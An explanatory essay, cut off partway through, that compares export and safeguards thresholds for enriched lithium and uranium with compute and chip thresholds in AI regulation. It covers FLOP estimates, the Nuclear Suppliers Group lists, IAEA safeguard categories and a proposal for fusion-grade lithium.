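# Enrichment thresholds and compute thresholds: can controls on enriched isotopes serve as a model for tracking AI chips?

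## Enriched isotopes, AI chips and what a control threshold does

Enriched isotopes are materials processed to contain a higher share of one kind of atom than they do in nature. Governments control trade in enriched uranium and enriched lithium because both have uses in energy technology and in nuclear weapons. AI chips are processors for the large parallel calculations needed to train and run artificial intelligence. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones since October 2022. Newer AI laws, including the European Union's, impose requirements on models trained with more than a specified amount of computation.

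All of these controls start at a numerical threshold. For uranium and lithium it is the percentage of one isotope, for chips it is mainly a speed, and for AI models it is a count of arithmetic operations. Regulators also sort uranium into grades, with stricter treatment for the higher ones, and some researchers want to sort AI chips, groups of chips or training runs in a similar way. Lithium is a weaker precedent for tracking AI chips than it may appear, because export controls on enriched lithium start at a single threshold, and separate grades for monitoring its supply chain exist only as a proposal from 2026.

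### Isotopes and enrichment

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that have different numbers of neutrons. The number in an isotope's name is its total count of protons and neutrons. Lithium has three protons, so lithium-6 has three neutrons and lithium-7 has four. Natural lithium is about 7.5 percent lithium-6 and 92.5 percent lithium-7. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, defines enrichment in its safeguards glossary as the amount of one isotope relative to all isotopes of the same element in a sample. Enrichment also means the process that changes this share, so "enrichment level" is the clearer term for the percentage.

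An enrichment level measures the proportion of an isotope in a material, not the amount of material. A gram and a tonne of reactor fuel can have the same enrichment level, so rules on nuclear material usually need to specify a weight as well.

Isotopes of an element are almost identical chemically but differ in their nuclear reactions, which reactors and weapons depend on. Uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction that releases energy, and most power reactors need a higher concentration of it than natural uranium contains. According to *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), a guide from the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, nearly all commercial reactor fuel is enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, and most advanced reactors in development would use fuel enriched to as much as 19.75 percent. Uranium enriched above 20 percent is used mainly in naval reactors, nuclear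 weapons and some research reactors.

Lithium-6 matters for a different reaction, in which it captures a neutron and yields tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that most planned fusion power plants would burn as fuel. Thermonuclear weapons use lithium-6 too. *Lithium Enrichment Threatens to Curb Fusion Deployment* (Ward, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers often expect to need lithium enriched to between 60 and 90 percent, although some designs that use solid lithium compounds might need only 30 percent. It puts the stock for a large plant at around 100 tonnes of lithium-6. Power reactors run on uranium enriched far below the levels that weapons require, whereas a fusion plant may need highly enriched lithium.

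Goods with both civil and military uses are called "dual-use". The term has a narrower meaning in nuclear trade, where the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, keeps two lists. The "trigger list" covers nuclear material such as uranium and the equipment made specially for it. The dual-use list covers goods that have other uses but could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive. AI chips are dual-use in the broader sense, since the same processor can run a chatbot or do work for a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

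### Chips, clusters and training runs

Most current AI models are neural networks, which process text, images or other data using very large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and consists mostly of multiplications and additions. An AI chip carries out enormous numbers of these operations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, notes in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that "AI accelerator" and "GPU" are other common names for such chips. Developers use them for research, training and inference, which means running finished models.

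One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing hardware that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are in different places. A data center is the site that houses, powers and cools the machines. The largest known data center in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates its computing capacity as equal to that of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A training run is the training of one model on such hardware, which takes weeks or months for a leading model.

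The unit for counting the work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures how fast hardware works. FLOP alone measures how much work a training run took in total, its "training compute". The two are as easy to confuse as a car's speed and the distance it has covered, and time connects them in the same way. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a method that amounts to this:

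training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds of running time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100. With a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second per chip, 30 percent utilization and 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

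The largest known run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 60,000 times as much. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100 chips would take nearly five months to do that much work.

That last figure depends on which H100 speed is used. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without it the speeds fall by half, according to a footnote in the datasheet that the reseller Colfax reproduces. The 16-bit speed is then about 989 trillion, a quarter of the 8-bit speed with sparsity. A rule that controls chips by speed has to specify the number format and whether to assume sparsity, or a seller and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether a chip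 is over the limit.

Comparing different makes of chip raises the same problem. Epoch AI measures mixed fleets in "H100-equivalents". It divides each type of chip's 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by an H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips of that type. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

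Half as many chips running for twice as long can do the same amount of work, so a limit on hardware and a limit on training compute are different controls, even when both are meant to cover the same models. In practice, longer runs can make up for fewer chips only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime.

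### Four jobs of a threshold

A threshold is a measured value above which a legal duty or control begins. The duty can be heavy or light, and public debate about "compute thresholds" often conflates rules with different purposes.

Many thresholds determine which goods need an export license. Controls on lithium, for example, cover all lithium enriched above its natural level, according to Ward and colleagues. US chip controls also use technical measures to select goods, and Sastry and colleagues describe them as aimed at the AI chips in data centers, with exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips. An exporter can still sell goods that cross a licensing threshold if an official approves the application. If officials refuse every application to export to a given country, the license requirement becomes a ban for buyers there.

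A threshold can instead decide who must report. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the EU AI Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may send arguments against the classification along with the notice. Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10²⁰ operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

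In nuclear safeguards, inspectors use thresholds to help decide how closely to look at a site. The IAEA sets its inspection goals using "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kilograms for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Holding a significant quantity does not break any rule, and a large fuel plant may hold many.

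Finally, a threshold can forbid something outright. For AI, such bans are mostly proposals so far. Sastry and colleagues discuss "compute caps", which would physically limit the connections between chips so that no one could join too many of them into one system. They present the idea as a possible mechanism and say that they disagree among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable.

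A threshold has to be more accurate for a ban than for a reporting rule. Sastry and colleagues report the concern that training compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. That imprecision is acceptable in a reporting rule, because the developer of a harmless model loses some hours to paperwork and the government learns something. A ban at the same threshold would stop that developer entirely, and it would still allow a dangerous model trained with slightly less compute. Evidence that a threshold works for reporting is therefore weak evidence that it would work for a ban.

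### Thresholds, tiers and tracing

A single threshold separates controlled items from uncontrolled ones, but a system of tiers with different duties for each needs at least two thresholds. Uranium has three tiers: natural, low-enriched (below 20 percent) and high-enriched (20 percent and above). Export law sets only one threshold for lithium, at the natural level, so samples at 10 percent and 90 percent are both above it. Ward and colleagues proposed in 2026 to separate a "fusion grade" from a "weapons grade", but did not say where the boundary should lie.

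Tracing means knowing where an item is and who holds it. How hard this is depends largely on the item's physical form. The IAEA distinguishes material in "item form", such as a fuel assembly or a drum that inspectors can identify individually, from material in "bulk form", such as gas, powder or loose pellets. Inspectors can count items and check their identities. They have to weigh and sample bulk material, and some of it stays behind in pipes and filters, where it is difficult to measure. AI chips are items. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can identify, count and track them, and they discuss an international registry of who holds which chip. A training run is an event that leaves behind only the model and whatever records the developer kept.

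Tiers help determine which items deserve close tracking and provide a standard for detecting false labels, but they do not trace the items themselves. Suppose a drum is labeled as uranium enriched to 4 percent and an inspector's sample shows 30 percent. The discrepancy has immediate consequences because the two values fall in different tiers with different duties. But if someone had removed the drum before the inspector arrived, only an inventory would have revealed the loss. Similarly, a customs officer who finds H100s in a crate of "gaming cards" has caught a false declaration, which is possible only because the law treats the two products differently. The officer would need a registry to find out where the rest of the shipment went.

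Ward and colleagues argue that sampling makes it evident to inspectors whether a uranium enrichment plant serves civil or military purposes. This is true of a plant that is supposed to make ordinary reactor fuel, but it is too strong as a general claim because naval and research reactors also use highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level from a sample, but they still have to infer the purpose. Purpose is harder to infer from chips, since Epoch AI notes that many clusters do work unrelated to AI on chips that could equally run AI.

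Controls on uranium, chips and training runs differ in what they measure, who does the measuring, and what happens when someone crosses the threshold. An inspector can take a uranium sample and have a laboratory check the operator's figure. A chip's maker publishes its speed, and a buyer can test it. For a training run, the developer holds the records, and outsiders mostly estimate. Epoch AI gives its most confident estimates a margin of a factor of three in either direction. For its least certain ones, such as its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports, the margin is a factor of about 31. With margins this wide, an outsider could easily place a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, so a rule based on training compute depends heavily on what developers disclose and on what a regulator can do if they disclose it late or wrongly.

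## Lithium-6: one legal threshold and a proposal for two grades

International control of enriched lithium rests on one entry, item 2.C.9, on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. The group's members agreed to create the list in 1992. They had learned that a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its parties from having nuclear weapons, had pursued a secret weapons program using dual-use goods that the group's earlier rules did not cover.

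### What the export-control entry covers

Item 2.C.9 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) applies to lithium with a higher share of lithium-6 than natural lithium has. It covers the metal, alloys, compounds, mixtures, manufactured goods, waste and scrap, and any product or device that contains enriched lithium. The only exemption is for thermoluminescent dosimeters, small detectors that store a record of the radiation they receive and release it as light when heated.

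A technical note in the list gives the natural abundance of lithium-6 as about 7.5 percent of the atoms, or 6.5 percent of the weight. The figures differ because a lithium-6 atom weighs about six-sevenths as much as a lithium-7 atom. The unit matters close to the threshold, because a sample at "7 percent" is enriched if the laboratory measured by weight but slightly depleted if it counted atoms. Chip speeds are similarly ambiguous unless the number format is stated.

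The entry has no minimum amount, so it covers a laboratory vial as well as a reactor's whole stock. It doesn't cover lithium enriched in the other isotope, lithium-7, which some fission plants use, because that material contains less lithium-6 than natural lithium does. Other entries cover plants and equipment for separating lithium isotopes, and lithium-6 "targets" designed for making tritium.

The wording of item 2.C.9 was the same in the 2019 and 2023 editions of the list. The current edition dates from 21 April 2026, when the IAEA published the group's decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025 together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported only one change to the dual-use list from its 2025 meeting, concerning turboexpanders, a type of cooling machine. Ward and colleagues still gave the natural level as the threshold in May 2026.

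The list has no legal force of its own. The group's members describe how it works in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA circulates on their behalf. The 48 participating governments commit to applying the guidelines through national law, and each decides on its own export licenses. The group does not decide jointly on license applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply.

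The US Commerce Department implements the dual-use list, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Enriched lithium is entry 1C233 on the department's control list. In April 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018), the department's export-control office, added entry 1A231, which requires a license to export or re-export lithium-6 targets for tritium production. The IAEA's published version of the list did not include the same item until October 2019. Such gaps are normal, because the group announces changes every year, the IAEA publishes them every three years, and each government chooses whether to act on the announcement or the publication. The same shipment may therefore need a license in one member country but not in another for a year or two.

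The guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) also advise an exporting government to set conditions on a license. It should obtain a statement from the buyer of how and where the goods will be used, and an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside safeguards. Officials weigh whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT, whether the goods suit the stated purpose, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the exporting government should secure a right of consent over any resale to a third country.

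### Boron, tritium and helium

The same list controls several other isotopes. Boron-10 has the same kind of rule as lithium-6, but the group set the thresholds for tritium and helium-3 differently.

| Material | Where control begins | Exempt products |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-6 | Any enrichment above the natural level, about 7.5 percent of atoms | Thermoluminescent dosimeters |
| Boron-10 | Any enrichment above the natural level, about 20 percent of atoms | None |
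| Tritium | Tritium and its compounds; mixtures with more than 1 tritium atom per 1,000 hydrogen atoms | Products or devices with less than 1,480 gigabecquerels of tritium |
| Helium-3 | Helium-3 and any mixture that contains it | Products or devices with less than 1 gram of helium-3 |

The lithium entry has one exemption, which the boron-10 entry lacks. Natural abundance is a convenient threshold because anything above it shows that someone has processed the material, and because using it requires no judgment about how much enrichment is dangerous.

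That approach would not work for tritium, which occurs in nature only in traces. The group instead uses a mixing ratio, below which mixtures are uncontrolled. It also exempts devices that contain less than 1,480 gigabecquerels of tritium, or about 4 milligrams (a gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second). Luminous exit signs contain less than that, so they can cross borders without a license under this rule. The rule for helium-3 has no mixing ratio, only the one-gram allowance for devices.

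An allowance per device exempts small uses without naming each one, but the lithium entry exempts only a named product. The maker of any other device containing even a tiny amount of enriched lithium therefore needs a license until the group amends the list.

The group has also set thresholds in the middle of a range. It controls hafnium alloys with more than 60 percent hafnium by weight, and beryllium alloys with more than 50 percent beryllium. Those thresholds measure an alloy's elemental content, not its isotopic enrichment. None of the four entries in the table has a second, higher enrichment threshold with stricter duties. Adding one for lithium would require a consensus of all 48 governments, which would then have to change their national laws.

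### What happens after a sale

The group's other list is called the trigger list because a sale of the goods on it "triggers" a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the country that receives them. The receiving country must therefore accept inspectors for uranium, but not for enriched lithium. The exporting government has the lithium buyer's statement and assurance on file, but no international inspector later checks whether the lithium is still where the buyer said it would be.

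Hammoud and Khan (2026) summarize a University of Manchester policy paper on this gap in *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy*. They note that lithium-6, tritium and deuterium (the other hydrogen isotope in fusion fuel) do not count as nuclear material under the NPT and fall outside IAEA safeguards. They also report that no UK regulator is responsible for preventing the diversion or misuse of fusion technologies. The British government has committed more than £2.5 billion to its 2026 fusion strategy, and companies say they will build commercial-scale plants in the 2030s.

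Hammoud and Khan argue that fusion falls into gaps between non-proliferation rules that governments wrote for other technologies. They accept that some rules still apply. Export controls cover fusion materials, and safeguards apply if a site declares uranium or plutonium. Their main example is a commercial plant that keeps lithium-6, deuterium and a large stock of tritium next to a strong source of neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into weapons-usable material. A rule may or may not cover each item, but no existing framework requires anyone to assess them together.

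They recommend that the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero set up a technical expert group to assess these risks and review export controls before companies build the plants. They say this would not require a new treaty.

Records of enriched lithium are also sparse, and no government appears to publish a running account of its stock. According to Hammoud and Khan, operators and governments manage today's research-scale inventories of fusion materials through bilateral agreements and working practice. They write that tritium has no internationally recognized accounting standard suited to commercial quantities, and that simulations suggest current monitoring technology could miss some tritium diversions.

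Canada has some of the pieces needed for such an account. According to the *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission licenses both imports and exports of goods taken mainly from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, so it can see trade in both directions. For certain exports of controlled nuclear substances, the regulations published by Justice Canada require exporters to report the previous year's shipments, giving the quantity, the country of origin, the date, each recipient's name and address, and the end use and location stated by the final recipient. These reports would show how much left the country and where it was supposed to go, but not how much remained at each site, which an inspector needs to know to detect a loss.

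Historical figures are also patchy. Ward and colleagues say public information on enrichment programs in general is scarce, but they cite US production of about 100 tonnes of lithium-6 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, between 1953 and 1963. They put current world capacity at close to zero and the price at about $50,000 per kilogram for small quantities, which mostly go to medical uses.

Because so little lithium-6 is traded, governments have had little reason to build a system for tracking it. Lithium-6 controls are therefore a precedent for licensing the sale of AI chips, but they provide very little experience of tracking controlled goods after the sale.

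### The proposal for two grades

Ward and colleagues expect the trade to grow enormously if fusion power succeeds. A fusion plant would make its own tritium in a "breeding blanket", a layer of lithium-bearing material around the reaction chamber. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium atom and releases one neutron. The blanket must use those neutrons to make at least one new tritium atom per reaction, and in practice about 20 percent more, to cover losses. Designers enrich the lithium because lithium-6 captures slow neutrons far more readily than lithium-7. In one design for a European demonstration plant, enriching the lithium to 60 percent lithium-6 raises tritium production by about a quarter.

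The quantities are large because a blanket holds far more lithium than the plant uses up. Ward and colleagues estimate that a plant producing one gigawatt of heat would consume about 100 kilograms of lithium a year but need a stock of 100 tonnes of lithium-6. Part of that stock would be in the working blanket and part in a second one, on standby or in reprocessing. The full stock is roughly as much lithium-6 as Oak Ridge made in a decade. Ward and colleagues sketch a first generation of ten commercial plants by 2050, which would need about 1,000 tonnes.

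Accounting for the lithium would also be hard, because an inventory of 100 tonnes measured to within 0.1 percent is uncertain by 100 kilograms, a year's consumption. Checking that nobody had removed lithium from a working plant would require more precise measurement, or seals and other means of letting inspectors count the blanket as a single item.

Ward and colleagues reason that developers will need high-purity lithium-6 to test their blankets, and that a future industry would have to ship far larger amounts around the world. Export controls treat all of it as sensitive. A developer who chooses a high enrichment level gets better tritium production but may lose customers in countries that cannot easily obtain the material. Ward and colleagues therefore ask how concentrated lithium-6 should be in commercial use.

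The proposal, which builds on the comparison with uranium sampling, is that lithium might also have a "fusion grade" and a "weapons grade". The fusion community would look for enrichment levels that still let a blanket breed enough tritium but are "demonstrably far from" the purity that weapons might require. Inspectors could then monitor the supply chain by sampling. If a company had declared its lithium fusion-grade and a sample came back well above the limit, inspectors would have grounds to investigate, whatever explanation the company offered.

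Under the second part of the proposal, governments might reduce export controls on lithium enriched below the new threshold so that fusion fuel could be traded more widely, perhaps only among countries that comply with the NPT. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction has a drawback, since fusion would then be available only to countries inside a rules-based order, while wind and solar power have no such condition.

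All enriched lithium already needs a license, so a second threshold would leave the rules for highly enriched lithium unchanged and relax them for the rest. The proposal would also add monitoring and inspection, which lithium does not have now. A government that relaxed licensing but postponed the monitoring would therefore have less control than it does today.

Ward and colleagues suggest all of this tentatively, in a short passage of a paper mainly about supply and cost. They do not name an inspecting body, a sampling schedule, a minimum quantity or a penalty. About the cutoff, they say only that the choice between 20 percent and 60 percent could significantly affect designs.

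### Where the cutoff would fall

A cutoff of 20 percent would put every enriched blanket design that the paper describes in the upper grade, from the solid blankets that might work with 30 percent to the liquid lead-lithium ones that go up to 90. The lower grade would then contain natural lithium, which is not under export control anyway, and slightly enriched lithium, which few designers currently plan to use. A cutoff of 60 percent would allow lighter treatment for the solid blankets at 30 percent, but most of the others, at 60 to 90 percent, would be at or above the limit.

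Civil demand thus extends to the top of the range, which is the proposal's most serious difficulty. A sample of 85 percent lithium-6 from a fusion supplier would be unremarkable today. Inspectors could treat it as a warning sign only after regulators had persuaded or forced the industry to design for lower enrichment. Even after such a change, developers testing blankets would still need high-purity material, so a laboratory's legitimate stock would be in the upper grade. Whether civil and military needs are far enough apart for a dependable limit is a separate question.

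Ward and colleagues ask the fusion community to identify suitable enrichment levels, but the community has only part of the information needed. It knows how much tritium a blanket produces with lithium enriched to 30 or 60 percent lithium-6, and what that lithium would cost. Governments with weapons programs know the military requirements and have little reason to publish them. If engineers argue in public while weapons experts advise in private, the cutoff could be set at whatever level makes reactors affordable, with a security justification that outsiders cannot check.

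Ward and colleagues calculate that at $5,000 per kilogram, 100 tonnes of lithium-6 would cost $500 million, about a quarter of the some $2 billion needed to build a one-gigawatt plant. Developers therefore have a financial reason to choose lower enrichment, whatever the export rules are. But a company that had already designed its blanket for 90 percent enrichment would gain from a high cutoff or from none.

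Richard Pearson, one of the four researchers, co-founded and works at Kyoto Fusioneering, a Japanese company that develops breeding-blanket technology. The paper discloses this commercial interest, which does not refute its argument. The paper also plainly describes problems that fusion companies might prefer to play down, including the expense and pollution of past lithium enrichment. But such a company could benefit from lighter export controls on blanket materials, which is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the threshold.

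Fusion developers might also avoid enrichment by using natural lithium. Ward and colleagues call this the most radical solution and discuss how a blanket could work with it. The main obstacle is lost neutrons. Each centimeter of steel between the reaction and the blanket reduces tritium production by 7 to 10 percent, and some reactor types need other equipment where the blanket would otherwise go. Pulsed reactors can surround the reaction more completely with the blanket. First Light Fusion, General Fusion, Zap Energy and Renaissance Fusion have proposed machines with a thin inner wall or none at all. No one has yet shown that these designs work as power plants. Lopes Cardozo, another of the researchers, is working on ways to reduce how much tritium a plant must breed.

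If natural-lithium blankets succeed, the existing threshold will be enough. Reactor fuel would be below it, and any enriched lithium in the supply chain would stand out more clearly than under a cutoff at 20 or 60 percent, because inspectors would have no legitimate fusion-grade stock to distinguish it from. Natural-lithium blankets would also avoid a risk that Ward and colleagues raise near the end of their paper. If companies developed cheap, large-scale lithium enrichment and fusion power then proved unworkable, it would be easier to make a sensitive material, with no energy benefit in return.

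A decision on grades would be less disruptive now than in ten years, because designers have not settled on their blankets. Hammoud and Khan make the same point about fusion rules in general. Ward and colleagues estimate that demonstration plants will need more than 100 tonnes of enriched lithium-6 in about ten years, as construction begins. Once suppliers have built factories for 90 percent material, a cutoff below that level would strand their investment.

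### Lighter rules for mixtures

Ward and colleagues also suggest that regulators could treat enriched lithium as a lower risk if the supplier embeds it in a form from which it is difficult to recover, such as a lithium-lead mixture, a solid compound or a molten salt. All three are leading candidates for blankets, but blankets of pure lithium would not benefit. They cite the "de minimis" rule in security controls as a precedent, which relaxes the requirements when a controlled substance is part of a larger mixture and hard to extract.

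Item 2.C.9 currently leaves no room for this because it expressly includes compounds and mixtures. A general note in the edition of the list that the IAEA published in 2019 covers extraction, but its purpose is to extend control. Under the note, governments should not let an uncontrolled product be used to get around controls on a component if that component is the product's principal element and can feasibly be removed. Officials should weigh quantity, value and the know-how involved. For a shipment of fusion blanket material containing tens of tonnes of lithium-6, the quantity and value would favour control even if extraction were difficult.

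The tritium entry is a closer precedent, since it already leaves dilute mixtures uncontrolled. Its threshold is a ratio of atoms, which a laboratory can measure, whereas "difficult to separate" is a judgment about chemistry and cost that may change as methods improve. Regulators would have to review it periodically, and two governments could reach different conclusions about the same salt.

The proposal's two ideas can also conflict. Ward and colleagues would consider lighter treatment for some mixtures, including liquid lead-lithium, but some designers want the lithium in that material enriched to 90 percent lithium-6. Such a blanket would be weapons grade by enrichment level but lower risk by chemical form, and Ward and colleagues do not say which should count for more.

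Lighter rules for mixtures would also apply to only part of the supply chain, such as finished blankets in transit. Monitoring would still have to cover enrichment plants, which produce the lithium before anyone mixes it into a blanket, and reprocessing, which blankets may need about every five years.

### The industry's case for light controls

Fusion companies and their supporters argue that fusion needs little new control because it neither uses nor produces fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Chew and Ngo (2026), in *Is Fusion Energy Proliferation Resistant?*, write that this makes fusion largely resistant to weapons proliferation and exempt from IAEA safeguards, except for concerns about tritium. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have already decided to treat fusion plants much like particle accelerators, with lighter rules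 than those for fission reactors.

Helion Energy, an American fusion company, has worked out the argument in more detail. Two of its employees co-wrote *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (Hua, Desai and colleagues, 2022), a paper on whether the NPT system covers fusion plants or should do so in future. One of them, Michael Hua, gave a talk on the subject in February 2026. According to the University of Illinois (2026), which hosted it, Hua argued that IAEA inspectors can already use "complementary access", a right to visit places beyond declared nuclear facilities, to confirm that a fusion plant has no undeclared nuclear material. Making fissile material with a fusion plant might also require uranium, or facilities for reprocessing or enrichment, which are subject to export controls and safeguards.

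This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a fusion plant could secretly produce plutonium. Hammoud and Khan are less reassured, because fusion sites are becoming more flexible and no safeguards requirement applies to the neutron source itself unless someone declares nuclear material there. The argument is much weaker for lithium-6. A visit to look for undeclared uranium would not show whether all the plant's lithium was accounted for, since lithium is not nuclear material and the operator has no duty to declare it to the IAEA.

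Domestic rules on tritium have a similar gap. In *Beyond Byproduct Rethinking Tritium in Fusion Technologies*, Loy argues that US fusion regulation, which treats tritium as a "byproduct material", may not adequately address its role in "vertical proliferation", the growth or improvement of arsenals in countries that already have nuclear weapons. Export controls don't address that risk because the material never crosses a border, and the same is true of lithium-6 that a country with nuclear weapons enriches for its own fusion program.

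The industry also argues, and Ward and colleagues partly agree, that controls on enriched lithium could shrink the market for any reactor that uses it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's record suggests that licensing has not often blocked civil trade. In the paper that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the group's members state that exporters have refused listed goods to few NPT countries, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. If lithium licenses followed that pattern, a fusion grade would spare most buyers some paperwork and delay but would rarely determine whether they could get the material. However, the record comes from the suppliers themselves, and for lithium it reflects a trade in small quantities, in which officials have never had to decide on a civil order for 100 tonnes.

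## Uranium: enrichment categories and material accounting

Ward and colleagues modeled their lithium grades on uranium, which governments have controlled by grade for decades. Several proposals for AI chips also use uranium as a model. Grade is only one of the factors that determine how closely inspectors examine a site. Inspectors also check each plant's records against the stock they find there.

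### The categories

The IAEA classifies uranium by the percentage of its weight that is uranium-235. Its categories include depleted, natural, low-enriched and high-enriched uranium. Depleted uranium contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium and is mostly a by-product of enrichment. High-enriched uranium contains 20 percent or more uranium-235, and most other writing calls it "highly enriched".

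High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is the upper part of the low-enriched range. "Assay" is the industry's word for enrichment level. HALEU is more a commercial term than a safeguards category. The US Energy Act of 2020 puts its lower limit at 5 percent, while *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2024) puts it at 10 percent.

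The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as "direct use" material, which a weapon maker could use without enriching it further, and uranium below 20 percent as "indirect use" material. Other duties change at other enrichment levels.

| Enrichment level | What changes there |
|---|---|
| Natural, about 0.7 percent | Above it, uranium counts as "special fissionable material", and operators account for it in grams instead of kilograms |
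| 5 percent | Above it, the minimum notice for a routine inspection falls from a week to 24 hours |
| 10 percent | Large stocks move from the lowest to the middle category of physical protection |
| 20 percent | Uranium becomes direct use material, a smaller amount counts as significant, and large stocks move to the top category of physical protection |

The notice periods come from the standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA may also make some routine inspections without notice. At certain enrichment plants that declare an enrichment level of 5 percent or less, inspectors can enter the production area at short notice. They measure the uranium and wipe surfaces with clean cloths to collect dust, because single particles can reveal that the plant has handled uranium above its declared level. Ward and colleagues have this kind of check in mind for lithium.

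Safeguards are meant to detect diversion by a government. Physical protection means the guards, barriers and alarms that stop thieves and saboteurs, and each government is responsible for its own. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, as revised in 2011, divide nuclear material into three categories by type and weight. Only uranium enriched to 20 percent or more can reach the top category. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent can go no higher than the middle category, and uranium below 10 percent no higher than the lowest, however much a site holds.

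### Amount and time

The significant quantities that guide inspections are 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms for all other uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors use these quantities to plan their work so that they can conclude, at the end of an accounting period, that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more from the site.

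A loss of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts as significant when it contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. In reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, that corresponds to nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium. At 20 percent enrichment, the threshold drops to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, even though uranium at 19.9 percent and uranium at 20.1 percent are practically the same material.

The IAEA also estimates a "conversion time", the time needed to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a weapon, on the pessimistic assumption that the necessary facilities exist and have been tested. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for its pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 percent enrichment. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the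 conversion time, although the IAEA may accept longer in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. A store of highly enriched uranium therefore needs much more frequent checks than a store of reactor fuel.

Another measure, the "effective kilogram", combines grade and amount in a single number. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × (enrichment level as a fraction)²

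Effective kilograms weight uranium by the square of its enrichment level, so a tonne at 4 percent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 40 percent counts as 160. The weighting rises smoothly, with no step at 20 percent. A place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a nuclear facility. A facility that holds no more than five, and processes no more than five a year, receives at most one routine inspection a year.

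The IAEA may treat two countries with identical stocks differently because it draws up a separate plan for each country, taking account of its safeguards agreement, its nuclear industry, the quality of its national accounting and how well it cooperates. If the IAEA has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can inspect some sites less intensively. After making an arrangement with the IAEA, a country may also temporarily remove uranium, even highly enriched uranium, from safeguards for a military purpose that its agreement allows, such as submarine propulsion.

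The IAEA may also end safeguards on uranium that has been used up, diluted until it has no relevant nuclear use, or made "practicably irrecoverable", for instance in an alloy or a ceramic. Ward and colleagues' idea of treating lithium mixtures more lightly has a closer precedent in this rule than in the export rules. Ending safeguards requires a judgment about each case, and for material going to non-nuclear uses the IAEA and the government must both agree that nobody could practicably recover it.

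### Keeping the accounts

Material accounting is like taking stock in a warehouse, except that much of the stock is powder or gas and every measurement has some error. The following example uses a hypothetical fuel factory that handles only uranium enriched to 4 percent.

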